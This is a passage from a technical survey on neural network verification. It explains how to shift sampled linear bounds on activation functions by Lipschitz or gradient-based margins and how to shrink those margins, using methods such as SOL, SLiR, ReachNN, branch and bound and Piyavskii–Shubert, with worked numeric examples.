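This threshold is small near the points where the line touches the function, which is where a small threshold matters most. Elsewhere, the gap between the two is wide enough to satisfy a larger one. Where the best line touches a smooth function inside the region, their slopes are equal. At a sample within δ of such a point, the slopes differ by at most L₂δ, so the first term is at most L₂δ² and the whole threshold is at most 1.5L₂δ². (The fitted line may have a slightly different slope from the best line, but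 in the example both have slope 1.) For the square, this bound is 3δ², which is three times the maximum violation of δ² for any even number of evenly spaced samples. Halving δ therefore divides the margin by four, whereas it only halves a margin of the form Lδ.

The table applies each margin to the fit x − 2/9 and gives the bound that follows for the small network.

| Source of the margin | Margin | Gap | Upper bound on y |
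|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum violation, known exactly | 1/36 | 0.083 | 0.750 |
| Second threshold, with gradient | 1/12 | 0.139 | 0.806 |
| Lipschitz constant of v, L = 1 | 1/6 | 0.222 | 0.889 |
| Constant of f plus slope, L = 3 | 1/2 | 0.556 | 1.222 |
| First threshold, 2L₁δ | 2/3 | 0.722 | 1.389 |

Even the gradient-based margin narrowly fails to prove y ≤ 0.8 with these four samples.

The advantage disappears when a line touches the function at the end of an interval, because the slopes need not agree there. The upper fit for the square is the chord from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is already sound. At x = 0 the chord has slope 1 and the parabola has slope 0, so the second threshold is 1/6 + 1/36 = 7/36. The clearance there is 0, so the rule unnecessarily raises the chord by about 0.194. Taking the absolute value of the slope difference discards its sign, which shows that the chord moves away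 from the parabola as x increases from 0.

### How close the shifted bound is to the best one

The previous section showed that the fit's signed gap is a lower bound on the best sound gap. The shifted fit's gap is an upper bound. Biktairov and Deshmukh compute this upper bound from the shift η, so they do not need to know the maximum violation. The two bounds differ by ηV, where V is the volume of the region, so the shifted fit's gap exceeds the best sound gap by at most ηV.

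In the example, the floor is 1/18, or 0.056. The gradient-based shift puts the ceiling at 0.139, and the true optimum of 0.083 lies between them. With the first threshold, the ceiling is 0.722. The optimum is still 0.083, but the floor and ceiling are now too far apart to show whether a better line is worth looking for.

Biktairov and Deshmukh also use the floor to assess other methods. They shift SOL's most accurate bound back past the function to get an underestimate of the optimal gap, then measure how much larger the gaps are for bounds from LinSyn, Paulsen and Wang's earlier tool.

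The first threshold leads to a simple version of SOL that needs only one fit. If the gap may exceed the optimum by at most ε, cells with

δ ≤ ε/((1 + G)L₁V)

are small enough, whatever line the linear program returns. For the square and ε = 0.01, this means δ = 0.0025, or about 200 cells. With the second threshold, ten evenly spaced samples achieve the same accuracy, since 3δ² is then 0.0093. In d variables, the simple version needs a number of cells proportional to 1/εᵈ, and Biktairov and Deshmukh found it too slow in practice. Most of those cells are far from the touching points, where a coarse division would do, so they start with large cells and split only the ones that require too large a shift.

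Linear functions are a bad case for these thresholds, even though they are the easiest functions to bound. If f(x) = 5x, the fit is f itself and the maximum violation is 0. The first threshold is still 10δ in every cell, because it adds the possible change in the line to the possible change in f, although the two cancel here. Since the line touches f everywhere, coarse cells are not enough in any region, and the number of cells is again proportional to 1/εᵈ. With the second threshold, the number of cells is proportional to the square root of 1/εᵈ if L₂ is a positive overestimate. If L₂ is set to its exact value of 0, the second threshold is 0.

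### What the fitted slope adds

A Lipschitz constant can produce a bound without any fit. Mathiesen and colleagues describe a construction that uses the function's value at one point c. If no point of the region is more than M from c, then

f(c) − LM ≤ f(x) ≤ f(c) + LM

throughout the region. Both bounds are constants, that is, lines with slope zero. Mathiesen and colleagues call them conservative and use them mainly to show that every function with a Lipschitz constant has some linear relaxation.

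For the square on [0, 1], with c = 1/2, L = 2 and M = 1/2, the bounds are −3/4 and 5/4, while the true range is 0 to 1. The lower bound has a gap of 13/12, which is larger than the gap of any line in the table above.

Adding the slope at c improves this considerably. Mathiesen and colleagues normally use the tangent at the centre and shift it by ½L₂M², the same remainder as in SOL's second threshold. For the square, this gives the lower line x − 1/2, with a gap of 1/3. If they also know that the function is convex, they can leave the lower line unshifted, which gives the best line, x − 1/4. The slope matters more as the region shrinks, because halving the region's width halves the zero-slope bound's margin, LM, but reduces the tangent's margin to a quarter.

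A sampled fit needs only function values to find a suitable slope, which is useful when the function has kinks, as a pixel's brightness does as the image rotates. The slope accounts for the function's overall trend, so the margin has to cover only the variation around it. How much this helps depends on which Lipschitz constant the verifier uses.

The function f(x) = 100x + sin x is steep but almost straight on [0, 1]. Its Lipschitz constant is 101, and the one-point construction gives a lower bound with a gap of about 50.5. With samples at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the sampled fit is the chord between the endpoints, which has slope 100.84. The difference between the chord and f has a slope of at most 0.31 in absolute value, so the margin is about 0.05 and the final gap is 0.09. If the verifier uses the same chord but bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference by adding the chord's slope to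 the constant of f, it gets L = 201.84, a margin of 33.6 and a gap of 33.7.

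## Obtaining a valid Lipschitz constant

The smallest Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest slope between any two points of the region. Samples include only some of these pairs, so the steepest slope between samples is a lower bound on the smallest constant, and usually falls below it. For x² with the usual four samples, the steepest sampled slope is 5/3, while the smallest valid constant is 2. A sound margin needs an upper bound on the constant, so the steepest sampled slope isn't enough.

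A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples can miss a steep slope completely. The function f(x) = max(0, 1 − 20|x − 1/2|) is zero except between 0.45 and 0.55, where it rises to 1 with slope 20 and falls back with slope −20. Its values at the sample points 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 are all zero, so the estimated constant, the upper fit and the margin are all 0. The resulting bound, f ≤ 0, is too low by 1 at x = 1/2. With the true constant of 20, the margin is 20/6, and the bound f ≤ 3.33 is loose but sound.

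A safety factor does not help here, because any multiple of 0 is 0. More samples help only by luck. Ten evenly spaced samples still miss the peak. Eleven include its tip and give an estimate of 10, but twelve land only on the foot of the peak on each side, and the estimate drops to 1. The upper fit is then 1/11 and the margin is 1/22, so the peak still rises 0.86 above the bound with the margin added.

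### Bounding the derivative

For many activation functions, the steepest slope has a closed form. The sigmoid has slope s(1 − s), where s is its value. This is largest at s = 1/2, so the constant is 1/4. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², which gives a constant of 1. Both slopes shrink as the input moves away from zero, so a neuron whose pre-activation bounds exclude zero has a smaller constant. On [2, 4], for example, the sigmoid's constant is 0.105.

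GELU has no simple formula for the points where it has a given slope, but a verifier that uses Lipschitz margins needs only the steepest slope, which is easy to find. The derivative of the slope is Φ′(x)(2 − x²), which is zero only at ±√2. GELU is steepest at √2, where its slope is about 1.129.

For more complicated formulas, a program can bound the derivative with interval arithmetic. It replaces every quantity in the formula with an interval and computes an interval that contains all possible results. As long as the program rounds outwards, this interval is never too narrow, so the resulting constant may be larger than necessary but is still valid.

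The interval is often too wide when a quantity occurs more than once in an expression. If s lies between 0.1 and 0.9, then so does 1 − s, and interval arithmetic bounds their product by 0.81. The true maximum is 0.25, because s and 1 − s cannot both be 0.9. Splitting the range of s at 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.45, and finer splits lower it further.

An interval for the slope of f also gives a much better constant for the violation function than adding the steepness of the line to the constant of f. If the slope of f lies in [p, q], the violation function ax + b − f(x) has slopes between a − q and a − p, so

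L = max(|a − p|, |a − q|)

is valid. For the square and the line x − 2/9, we have p = 0, q = 2 and a = 1, so L = 1, while the sum gives 3. The interval retains the sign of the slope, so the common trend of the line and the function cancels.

Kern and colleagues obtain part of this benefit from a plain constant for f. They first bound f between two neighbouring samples, then subtract the line. In the running example, f has the constant 2 and the line has slope 1. Moving right from x = 1/3, the violation can grow at a rate of at most 3, because the line rises by 1 while f may fall by 2. Moving left from x = 2/3, the rate is at most 1, because the line falls too. The two limits meet at x = 5/12, where the violation is at most 1/4, so the margin is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Kern and colleagues prove that this method is never worse than adding the constants.

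With several variables, the same calculation for each partial derivative gives one constant per coordinate. For example, let f(x, y) = σ(x)·tanh(y), with x in [−1, 1] and y in [0, 0.5]. The partial derivative in x is σ′(x)·tanh(y), which is at most 0.25 × 0.462 = 0.116. The partial derivative in y is σ(x)·tanh′(y), which is at most 0.731. For both coordinates to contribute equally to the margin, samples should therefore be about six times closer together in y than in x.

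### A separate constant for each part of the region

A single Lipschitz constant must bound the steepest slope in the region, even if the largest violation occurs where the function is flatter. In the running example, the violation function has slope 1 − 2x, so its constant is 1 on [0, 1] but 1/3 on [1/3, 2/3]. Using the smaller constant on the middle third reduces the margin there from 1/6 to 1/18.

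On [0, 1/3] the constant is still 1, but the violation function has positive slope throughout, so its maximum is at x = 1/3, where its sampled value is 0. The last third is the mirror image, so neither outer third needs a shift, and 1/18 is enough for the whole line. The corrected line is x − 5/18, with a gap of 1/9. In the small network it gives y ≤ 0.778, which proves y ≤ 0.8 with the original four samples. The gradient-based margin of 1/12 narrowly failed to prove this.

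SLiR, the 2026 method of Kern and colleagues, accepts such local constants for activation functions. The user supplies a list of intervals with a constant for each, and between two neighbouring samples the method uses the largest constant that applies there. Kern and colleagues tested this refinement and the tighter bound from the previous subsection on 600 verification problems, 100 images for each of six activation functions. After optimizing the slopes, SLiR proved 356 properties with neither refinement, 357 with local constants alone, 359 with the tighter bound alone, and 360 with both. Using both also reduced the total time by about a tenth, although either one alone increased it.

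These gains are small, probably because SLiR adds samples until it brings the bound within a tolerance or reaches an iteration limit, so a loose constant mainly increases the number of samples it takes. Local constants should matter more when the function is slow to evaluate or has several variables.

### Functions with kinks

ReLU has no derivative at 0, and the narrow peak has none at its tip or at either foot. Batten and colleagues prove that such points can be ignored if the function is Lipschitz continuous. The constant for a coordinate is then the supremum of the absolute value of the partial derivative over the points where the function is differentiable. The peak's slopes are 0, 20 and −20, so its constant is 20.

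The proof restricts the function to the straight segment between two points. A Lipschitz function of one variable has a derivative almost everywhere, and the integral of this derivative equals the total change, so the change is at most the steepest slope times the distance. With several variables, however, the whole segment may run along a kink. For example, |x − y| is not differentiable anywhere on the line x = y. A lemma from earlier work shows that slopes along such a segment cannot exceed the bound given by the slopes in the same direction at points where the function is differentiable.

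The theorem lets a verifier split a function at its kinks, bound the derivative on each smooth piece, and use the largest bound as the Lipschitz constant. Batten and colleagues do this for the brightness of a pixel under rotation.

Jordan (2020) warns in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that applying the chain rule at a kink can give incorrect results, even for ReLU networks. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But if a program uses 0 as the slope of ReLU at the kink, the chain rule gives a slope of 0 at x = 0. A verifier can avoid this error by allowing every slope from 0 to 1 at the kink. The chain rule then gives the interval [0, 2], which is too wide but contains the correct slope.

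### Functions without a finite constant

The theorem about kinks fails without assuming Lipschitz continuity. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 has slope 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it has no derivative. Ignoring that point would give a constant of 0. Continuity alone is not enough. The Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1, yet its slope is 0 wherever it is differentiable. A verifier must therefore show that a constant exists before calculating one from derivatives. Batten and colleagues do so by noting that their function is a composition of Lipschitz functions.

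Samples do not reveal the problem, because the slope between two distinct samples is always finite. Suppose a function jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.6. The four samples have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the lower fit is 1.5x − 0.5. The steepest sampled slope of the violation function is 1.5, which suggests a margin of 0.25. Just to the left of the jump, however, the line exceeds the function by almost 0.4. If the verifier knows where the jump is, it can split the region there and use a separate Lipschitz constant on each side. It must then treat the limits from both sides as additional sampled values.

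For √x, the slope between 0 and a sample at h is 1/√h, so the estimated Lipschitz constant grows without limit as h shrinks. Interval arithmetic shows this immediately, because the derivative 1/(2√x) has no finite upper bound on an interval that includes 0.

The verifier can avoid this problem by treating a small piece near 0 separately. The upper fit to the usual four samples is about 0.717x + 0.338. On [0, 0.01], √x increases from 0 to 0.1, so it stays well below this line and this piece needs no Lipschitz constant. On [0.01, 1], the slope of √x lies between 0.5 and 5. The violation function, which for an upper bound is √x minus the line, therefore has a Lipschitz constant of about 4.28 there. This is finite but large, so it would help to take more samples near 0.01 than near 1, or to use several local constants.

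### When the function is a neural network

Sometimes the function to bound is a whole network. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, one for each feasible combination of active and inactive neurons, and its Lipschitz constant is the slope of the steepest piece. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for Euclidean distance, and Jordan shows that even approximating it is hard in general.

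A simple upper bound comes from multiplying the layers' constants. The norm of a layer's weights is the largest factor by which they can stretch a distance, and ReLU never stretches a distance further. The product is valid but ignores cancellation. Consider

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 on [0, 1] and is constant elsewhere. If we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2. The product is 2, although the true constant is 1. On [2, 3] the function does not change at all, and the product is still 2.

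Pre-activation bounds give a tighter local constant. On [2, 3], both neurons have positive inputs, so both ReLUs have slope 1 and the network's slope is 1 − 1 = 0. On [0.5, 1.5], the first ReLU has slope 1 and the second may have any slope from 0 to 1, so the network's slope lies between 0 and 1. This gives a constant of 1, which is exact for that interval. The pre-activation bounds must be sound. If they wrongly exclude zero, the calculation treats a ReLU's slope as constant when it can vary, and the resulting Lipschitz constant may be too small.

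*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends this calculation to deeper networks. The method works backwards from the output and multiplies the slopes of successive layers. At a ReLU whose state is uncertain, it must multiply the slope J accumulated so far by an unknown number between 0 and 1. If J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the result does too, and an earlier method, RecurJac, uses this interval. Shi and colleagues instead enclose the result between the lines J/2 − 3/4 and J/2 + 3/4, which are half as far apart as the ends of that interval. They can then apply backsubstitution to the slopes just as a verifier applies it to the network's values. If time allows, they also split uncertain neurons into an active and an inactive case.

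On a small network, this method gave a constant of 12.28 without splitting, compared with an exact value of 12.13 and a product of norms of 24.31. When the hidden layers were twice as wide, Jordan's exact method did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and its upper bound at that point was 102.64. Shi and colleagues obtained 17.45 in about six seconds. The following table shows their results without splitting on larger image classifiers, averaged over 100 images.

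| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet photographs, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

Splitting reduced the first value from 688 to 397 but hardly changed the second. Even the best constants in the last two rows are too large to be useful for a sampled margin. With a constant of 25,096, a margin of 0.1 requires a sample within 0.000004 of every point, in a space with thousands of dimensions.

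Other methods compute the bound by convex optimization. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai et al., 2023) adds a test that can confirm the computed bound is exact. Its convex programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so it first constructs a smaller network that behaves identically near the input of interest. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) computes constants in advance for selected directions and reuses them while splitting the input region.

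The term "local Lipschitz constant" can also mean something weaker. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) measures changes only from one nominal input. For ReLU on [−1, 1] with nominal input −1, this gives 1/2, because the function rises by 1 over a distance of 2, even though its slope between 0 and 1 is 1. Such a constant is enough for a margin if the nominal input is the sample, since the margin compares each point only with a sample. But a verifier can't reuse it at another sample in the same region.

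### ReachNN and the error of a polynomial fit

Sampling is more practical for networks with few inputs, such as controllers. A neural controller reads the state of a physical system, for example the position and speed of a cart, and returns a control signal. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) computes a set that contains all the states such a system can reach. It replaces the controller κ on a box of states with a polynomial P and bounds the error of the replacement.

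One method computes a Lipschitz constant L for the controller in one pass through its layers. For each layer, it finds the pre-activation bounds, takes the steepest slope of the activation function within them, and multiplies that slope by the norm of the weights. With ReLU, it leaves out neurons that are inactive throughout the input box. L is the product of the resulting values over all layers. This bound is tighter than one based on each activation function's global constant, but it still ignores cancellation between layers.

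They then divide the box into cells and compare the polynomial with the controller at the centre c of each cell. If D is the length of a cell's diagonal, every point x in the cell satisfies

|P(x) − κ(x)| ≤ |P(c) − κ(c)| + L·D.

The second term allows for the change in both functions between c and x, which are at most D/2 apart, as in the bound of Dobrovoczki and Kis. The polynomial is a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted average of the controller's values on a grid, and L is valid for it too. The largest right-hand side over all cells bounds the error on the whole box. As the cells shrink, this bound approaches the exact maximum error. Huang and colleagues also give a bound that needs no error samples, but it is often much looser.

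Adding the polynomial's change to the controller's is safe but pessimistic, since a good polynomial rises and falls with the controller. On one benchmark with two inputs, Huang and colleagues observed errors of around 10⁻¹² at many sampled points for a ReLU controller. They report a certified error bound of 0.009 for that controller, so almost all of the bound comes from the margin. ReachNN handled controllers that mix activation functions, which the two tools they compared it with could not. But it was slow, mainly because of the number of samples. On the first benchmark, it took 3,184 seconds for the ReLU controller, compared with 41 seconds for Sherlock, a tool specialized for ReLU.

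The constant matters even more with four inputs. Huang and colleagues computed a constant of 874.5 for a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart. The starting box has sides of 0.05, so their formula requires 8,745 cells per side to keep L·D below 0.01, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ in total. In their test, the error bound grew so quickly that the analysis became unusable by the tenth of 25 control steps.

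They then trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on the product of its layer norms. The second network's Lipschitz constant was 14.7, which reduces the number of cells needed to 147 along each side and the total by a factor of about 12 million. The enclosure of the reachable states became much tighter, and the second network performed about as well as the first in simulation. The guarantee applies only to the second network, so the system has to use that one as its controller.

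## Reducing the margin by branch and bound

On an even grid, halving the margin Lδ takes twice as many samples in one dimension and eight times as many in three. Most of the new samples land where the violation is far below its maximum, so they do nothing to reduce the margin. Branch and bound starts with large cells and splits only those that could still contain the maximum. Batten and colleagues use it to correct their bounds on pixel brightness, closely following the procedure of Balunović and colleagues.

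The fitted line stays fixed throughout the search. If a one-dimensional cell has centre c and half-width h, the violation function v satisfies

v(c) ≤ maximum of v over the cell ≤ v(c) + Lh.

The search records the largest violation computed so far, called the best value, and repeats three steps:

1. Evaluate v at the centre of each new cell and add Lh to get an upper bound for that cell.
2. Discard every cell whose upper bound is below the best value, since the maximum cannot be there.
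3. Halve every cell whose upper bound exceeds the best value by more than the tolerance ε. If there is no such cell, stop.

When the search ends, the maximum violation lies between the best value found and the highest upper bound of any remaining cell, which differ by at most ε. The margin has to be the larger of the two. It exceeds the maximum violation by at most ε, so the final gap is at most εV larger than after an exact correction, where V is the volume of the region.

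### The search on the running example

The line x − 2/9 has the violation function 1/36 − (x − 1/2)², with L = 1 on [0, 1]. The first cell is the whole interval, and the violation at its centre is 1/36, or 0.028, so the cell's upper bound is 0.028 + 0.5 = 0.528. With ε = 0.01, the search continues as follows.

| Round | Half-width | Cells evaluated | Highest upper bound | Cells split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
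| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.528 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.215 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 0.137 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 0.086 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 8 | 0.058 | 4 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 8 | 0.043 | 4 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 8 | 0.037 | 0 |

In the third round, the two outer cells, [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1], have an upper bound of 0.012. This is below the best value of 0.028, so the search discards them.

The first evaluation found the maximum violation. The other 34 only prove that no point has a much larger violation, which is the purpose of the search in a verifier.

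With a margin of 0.037, the small network from the first section gets the bound y ≤ 0.760, close to the 0.75 from an exact correction. To prove y ≤ 0.8, the search could stop after the fifth round, with 19 evaluations. But ten equal cells would also be enough, so branch and bound saves nothing at such a loose tolerance.

Branch and bound saves work at tighter tolerances. At half-width h, a cell can survive only if its centre is within about √h of the maximum, because further away the violation is more than h below its peak. The number of surviving cells is therefore proportional to 1/√h, while a uniform grid needs a number proportional to 1/h.

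The search takes much less computation if the verifier recomputes the Lipschitz constant for every cell. The pseudocode of Batten and colleagues allows this because the bound for a cell depends on the gradient in that cell. The slope of the violation function here is 1 − 2x, so the constant shrinks towards zero near the maximum. The two cells next to x = 1/2 then have upper bounds only 3h² above the maximum, and from the third round on, the search discards all the others. Each round takes four evaluations and divides the remaining error by four.

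| Evaluations needed | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cells, L = 1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Branch and bound, L = 1 | 35 | 463 |
| Branch and bound, new constant for each cell | 15 | 27 |

Batten and colleagues also evaluate four evenly spaced points in each cell to find a value near the maximum early. The maximum in this example happens to be at a cell's centre, but the extra points help when it is not.

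### How the shape of the violation affects the cost

The saving depends on how much of the region has a violation close to the maximum. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study algorithms that see only function values and must certify their answer to within ε. They prove that, under a weak assumption on the region, the optimal number of evaluations is nearly proportional to

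∫ dx / (max v − v(x) + ε)ᵈ,

where d is the number of variables. Points where the violation is far below its maximum contribute little to the integral.

For ε = 0.0001 on [0, 1], the integral is about 17 if the violation has a sharp peak, −|x − 1/2|, 310 for the parabola in the running example, and 10,000 for a constant violation. The sharp peak needs few evaluations because the violation drops as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows, so even large cells near the peak can be discarded. When the violation is constant, no cell can be discarded until its half-width is small enough, and an even grid needs fewer evaluations than repeated halving. For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the grid takes 50 and repeated halving takes 127.

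The search with a new constant for each cell needed only 27 evaluations at ε = 0.0001, far fewer than the estimate from the integral. This is consistent with the theorem because that search also uses information about the slope. With that information, even a constant violation takes only one evaluation, since its slope is zero. The search needs many evaluations when the violation is nearly flat and the Lipschitz constant is also loose.

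### The Piyavskii–Shubert method

Evaluating the centre of a cell ignores what neighbouring samples already show. A method that Piyavskii and Shubert published in 1972 uses the samples at both ends of an interval. Starting from a sample p, the violation can rise at a rate of at most L to the right, and starting from the next sample q, it can rise at most that fast to the left. The two lines

v(p) + L(x − p) and v(q) + L(q − x)

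are both upper bounds between p and q. They form a tooth, whose tip is at height

(v(p) + v(q))/2 + L(q − p)/2.

If the two sampled values are equal, the tip is midway between them. Otherwise it is closer to the sample with the larger value. The teeth form a saw over the whole interval, and the tip of the tallest tooth is an upper bound on the maximum violation.

The method then evaluates v at the tip of the tallest tooth. The new sample replaces that tooth with two smaller ones, whose tips are both halfway in height between the old tip and the new value. This repeats until the tallest tip is within the tolerance.

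In the running example, the four samples used for the fit give three teeth, with heights 1/18, 1/6 and 1/18. Evaluating at the middle tip, x = 1/2, gives 1/36 and lowers the upper bound from 0.167 to 0.097. Two more evaluations lower it to 0.060, which is enough to prove y ≤ 0.8. The proof takes seven evaluations, including the four from the fit, compared with 19 for halving cells. Getting within 0.01 of the maximum takes 21, again including those four, compared with 35.

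With several variables, each sample is the tip of a cone instead of the meeting point of two lines. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, 2020) describes the resulting upper bound as a piecewise-conic function. Finding its highest point is itself an optimization problem, so boxes are more convenient in higher dimensions.

Bouttier also shows that the method does not need a Lipschitz constant for the whole function. The function only has to fall away from its maximum, at x*, at a rate of at most L, and it may even jump elsewhere. The cone from any sample xᵢ then has a height of at least v(x*) at x*, so the upper bound still holds. A verifier can rarely use this weaker condition, because the location of the maximum is unknown and the condition would have to be proved for every candidate.

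### Subtracting the line exactly

SLiR, the method of Kern and colleagues, bounds f first and then subtracts the line, instead of adding the line's slope a to the Lipschitz constant L_f of f. This changes the shape of the teeth.

If a is positive, the violation of a lower bound can rise at a rate of L_f + a to the right but only L_f − a to the left. So one side of each tooth stays where it was, and the other becomes less steep. If the line touches f at both samples and they are a distance w apart, the tip drops from

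w(L_f + |a|)/2 to w(L_f² − a²)/(2L_f),

which multiplies its height by 1 − |a|/L_f. On [1/3, 2/3] in the running example, this halves the upper bound from 1/2 to 1/4. Evaluating the violation at the new tip, x = 5/12, reduces the bound to 0.193, whereas one evaluation with the standard teeth reduces theirs to 0.264.

The improvement is greatest when the line is almost as steep as the function can be. For 100x + sin x on [0, 1], where the line has slope 100.84 and L_f is 101, the margin falls from 33.6 to 0.053 with the same four samples. If the line is horizontal, the margin does not improve.

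When a line is steeper than L_f, both sides of the tooth slope the same way, and the highest point is at one end of the interval. Kern and colleagues therefore include the function values at both ends when they compute the result. A line fitted to samples in one dimension is never steeper than L_f.

SLiR first approximates the activation function with a piecewise linear function made of chords, and uses this search to shift each chord until it is sound. It then computes the offset for each new slope from the shifted pieces instead of the original function, so it does not have to repeat the search for every line it tries. For each chord, the search starts with 100 evenly spaced samples and stops at a tolerance of 0.0001 or after 1,000 further steps. Stopping early is safe because the tallest tip is a valid upper bound at every stage.

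Each chord follows the function to within about 0.0001, so the violation is almost flat and the search can rule out very little. The search is still practical because the chords are short. Near zero, where GELU bends most, a chord with this accuracy is about 0.03 long, so the 100 starting samples are about 0.0003 apart.

### Refitting the line between rounds

Branch and bound can find the right shift for a line, but it cannot correct a poor slope. For example, the line 5x/6 − 1/6 from the second section has a gap of 0.090 even after an exact correction, compared with 0.083 for the best line.

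SOL, the method of Biktairov and Deshmukh, fits a new line after each round of splitting:

1. Divide the region into a few large cubes and evaluate f at their centres.
2. Fit the line that is best at the centre of the region among those respecting all these values.
3. For each cube, compute the shift that would make this line sound there, using the thresholds described earlier.
4. Split each cube that needs a shift of more than ε/V into 2ᵈ cubes of half the size, and go back to step 2.
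5. When no cube needs splitting, shift the line by ε/V.

The result is sound, and its gap is within ε of the best possible. The new samples reduce the shift and improve the fit where the line touches the function.

For the square with ε = 0.01 and four starting cells, SOL with the gradient-based threshold needs three rounds.

| Round | Cells | Fitted line | Largest shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
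| 1 | 4 | x − 0.2344 | 0.0469 |
| 2 | 6 | x − 0.2461 | 0.0117 |
| 3 | 8 | x − 0.2490 | 0.0029 |

The fit approaches the best line, x − 0.25. Each round splits only the two cells next to x = 1/2, so the total is 12 function values. An even grid would need about 200 cells under the threshold that uses only the Lipschitz constant of f. The last step shifts the line by the full 0.01, although 0.0029 would be enough, so the gap is 0.092 instead of 0.085.

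### SOL's worst case and measured time

Biktairov and Deshmukh derive a limit on SOL's running time from the smallest cube it can split. SOL never splits a cube as small as those in its simple, one-fit version, so the number of cubes is again O(ε⁻ᵈ). Each round adds at least one cube, so the number of rounds has the same limit. For a fixed number of variables, a round takes time proportional to the number of cubes, because linear programs of this kind can be solved in linear time. Multiplying the two limits gives a worst-case running time of O(ε⁻²ᵈ).

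This is pessimistic, since a round that splits only one cube is unusual. In the typical case they describe, the best line touches the function at d separate points, and the function curves away from the line in every direction at each one. At a distance r from such a point, the clearance is proportional to r². The slopes of the line and the function differ in proportion to r, so the gradient-based threshold for a cube of size δ is roughly proportional to rδ. A cube is therefore small enough once δ is below some fixed fraction of r.

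Cubes can therefore double in size each time the distance from the touching point doubles, so each ring between distances r and 2r from that point contains about the same number of cubes. The number of rings grows only with log(1/ε). This is why Biktairov and Deshmukh say that O(log(1/ε)) samples are enough to verify a bound in the typical case. The threshold without the gradient does not shrink near a touching point, so it does not give this logarithmic count.

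A Lipschitz constant for the gradient also helps the Piyavskii–Shubert method. *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii--Shubert Algorithm and Its Variants* (2021) bounds the sum of the gaps between each evaluated value and the optimum. After T evaluations, this sum is O(L log T) with only a Lipschitz constant L for the function, but O(H), regardless of T, with a constant H for the gradient. This limits how much effort the search spends on poor points, but is not enough by itself to determine when the verifier can certify the result.

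Biktairov and Deshmukh measured SOL's time on 1,000 random intervals for each of three activation functions (GELU, Swish and LogLog). The time grew roughly as log²(1/ε). At that rate, SOL would take about four times as long with ε = 10⁻⁸ as with ε = 10⁻⁴, whereas in the worst case it could take 10⁸ times as long. This growth is plausible because both the number of rounds and the number of samples per round should grow with log(1/ε). All three functions have one variable, so the experiment does not test whether the time remains a power of the logarithm in higher dimensions, as they hope.

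The good case fails when the line touches the function at more than a few separate points. The extreme example is a linear function, which the line touches everywhere. SOL then splits every cube in every round until it has a full uniform grid, unless it uses the exact gradient constant of 0.

Other functions fall in between. The best lower bound for f(x, y) = x² on the unit square touches it along the whole line x = 1/2. Cubes along that line must have side lengths proportional to √ε, so their number grows as 1/√ε instead of log(1/ε).

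Activation functions can cause the same problem. On [5, 8], GELU differs from the identity function by less than 0.000002, so both lines almost coincide with it. Over all inputs, GELU's slope changes by at most 0.80 per unit. With this constant and ε = 0.0001, SOL would need about 160 cells to verify a line. With a constant computed for [5, 8] alone, about 0.00003, it needs only two.

### The effect of dimension

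An even grid soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Suppose the violation function has Lipschitz constant 1 in each coordinate on a unit box, and the error must be at most 0.01. In one dimension, each cell can have a half-width of 0.01, so 50 cells are enough. In three dimensions, the error adds up over the coordinates, so the half-width can be only 1/300, and the grid needs 150 cells along each side, or 150³ ≈ 3.4 million in total. In d dimensions, it needs (50d)ᵈ cells.

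Branch and bound reduces the number of cells, but that number still grows exponentially with the dimension. In the three-dimensional version of the running example, the violation is 1/36 minus the squared distance from the centre of the box, and its constants are exactly those above. At the finest level, only cells within about 0.1 of the centre have an upper bound above the maximum. These are about 14,000 cells, or 0.4% of the grid.

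If the verifier also recomputes the constants for each cell, the whole search takes 777 evaluations. The number of cells that survive a round no longer depends on ε, but it still depends on the dimension. Once this number settles, 2 cells around the maximum survive each round in one dimension, 12 in two and 56 in three. Each surviving cell then splits into 2ᵈ cells.

Cutting a cell along only one coordinate produces two new cells instead of 2ᵈ, but the verifier must then choose the coordinate. Batten and colleagues call this choice non-trivial and give a rule only for the one-parameter case, where they split at the midpoint. A natural choice is the coordinate with the largest product of Lipschitz constant and width, because it contributes most to the upper bound. For a box measuring 0.1 by 1 with constants 1 and 0.01 respectively, the upper bound exceeds the value at the centre by 0.055.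 Halving the short side reduces this gap to 0.03, while halving the long side reduces it only to 0.0525.

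## Certifying image classifiers against rotation, scaling, shearing and translation

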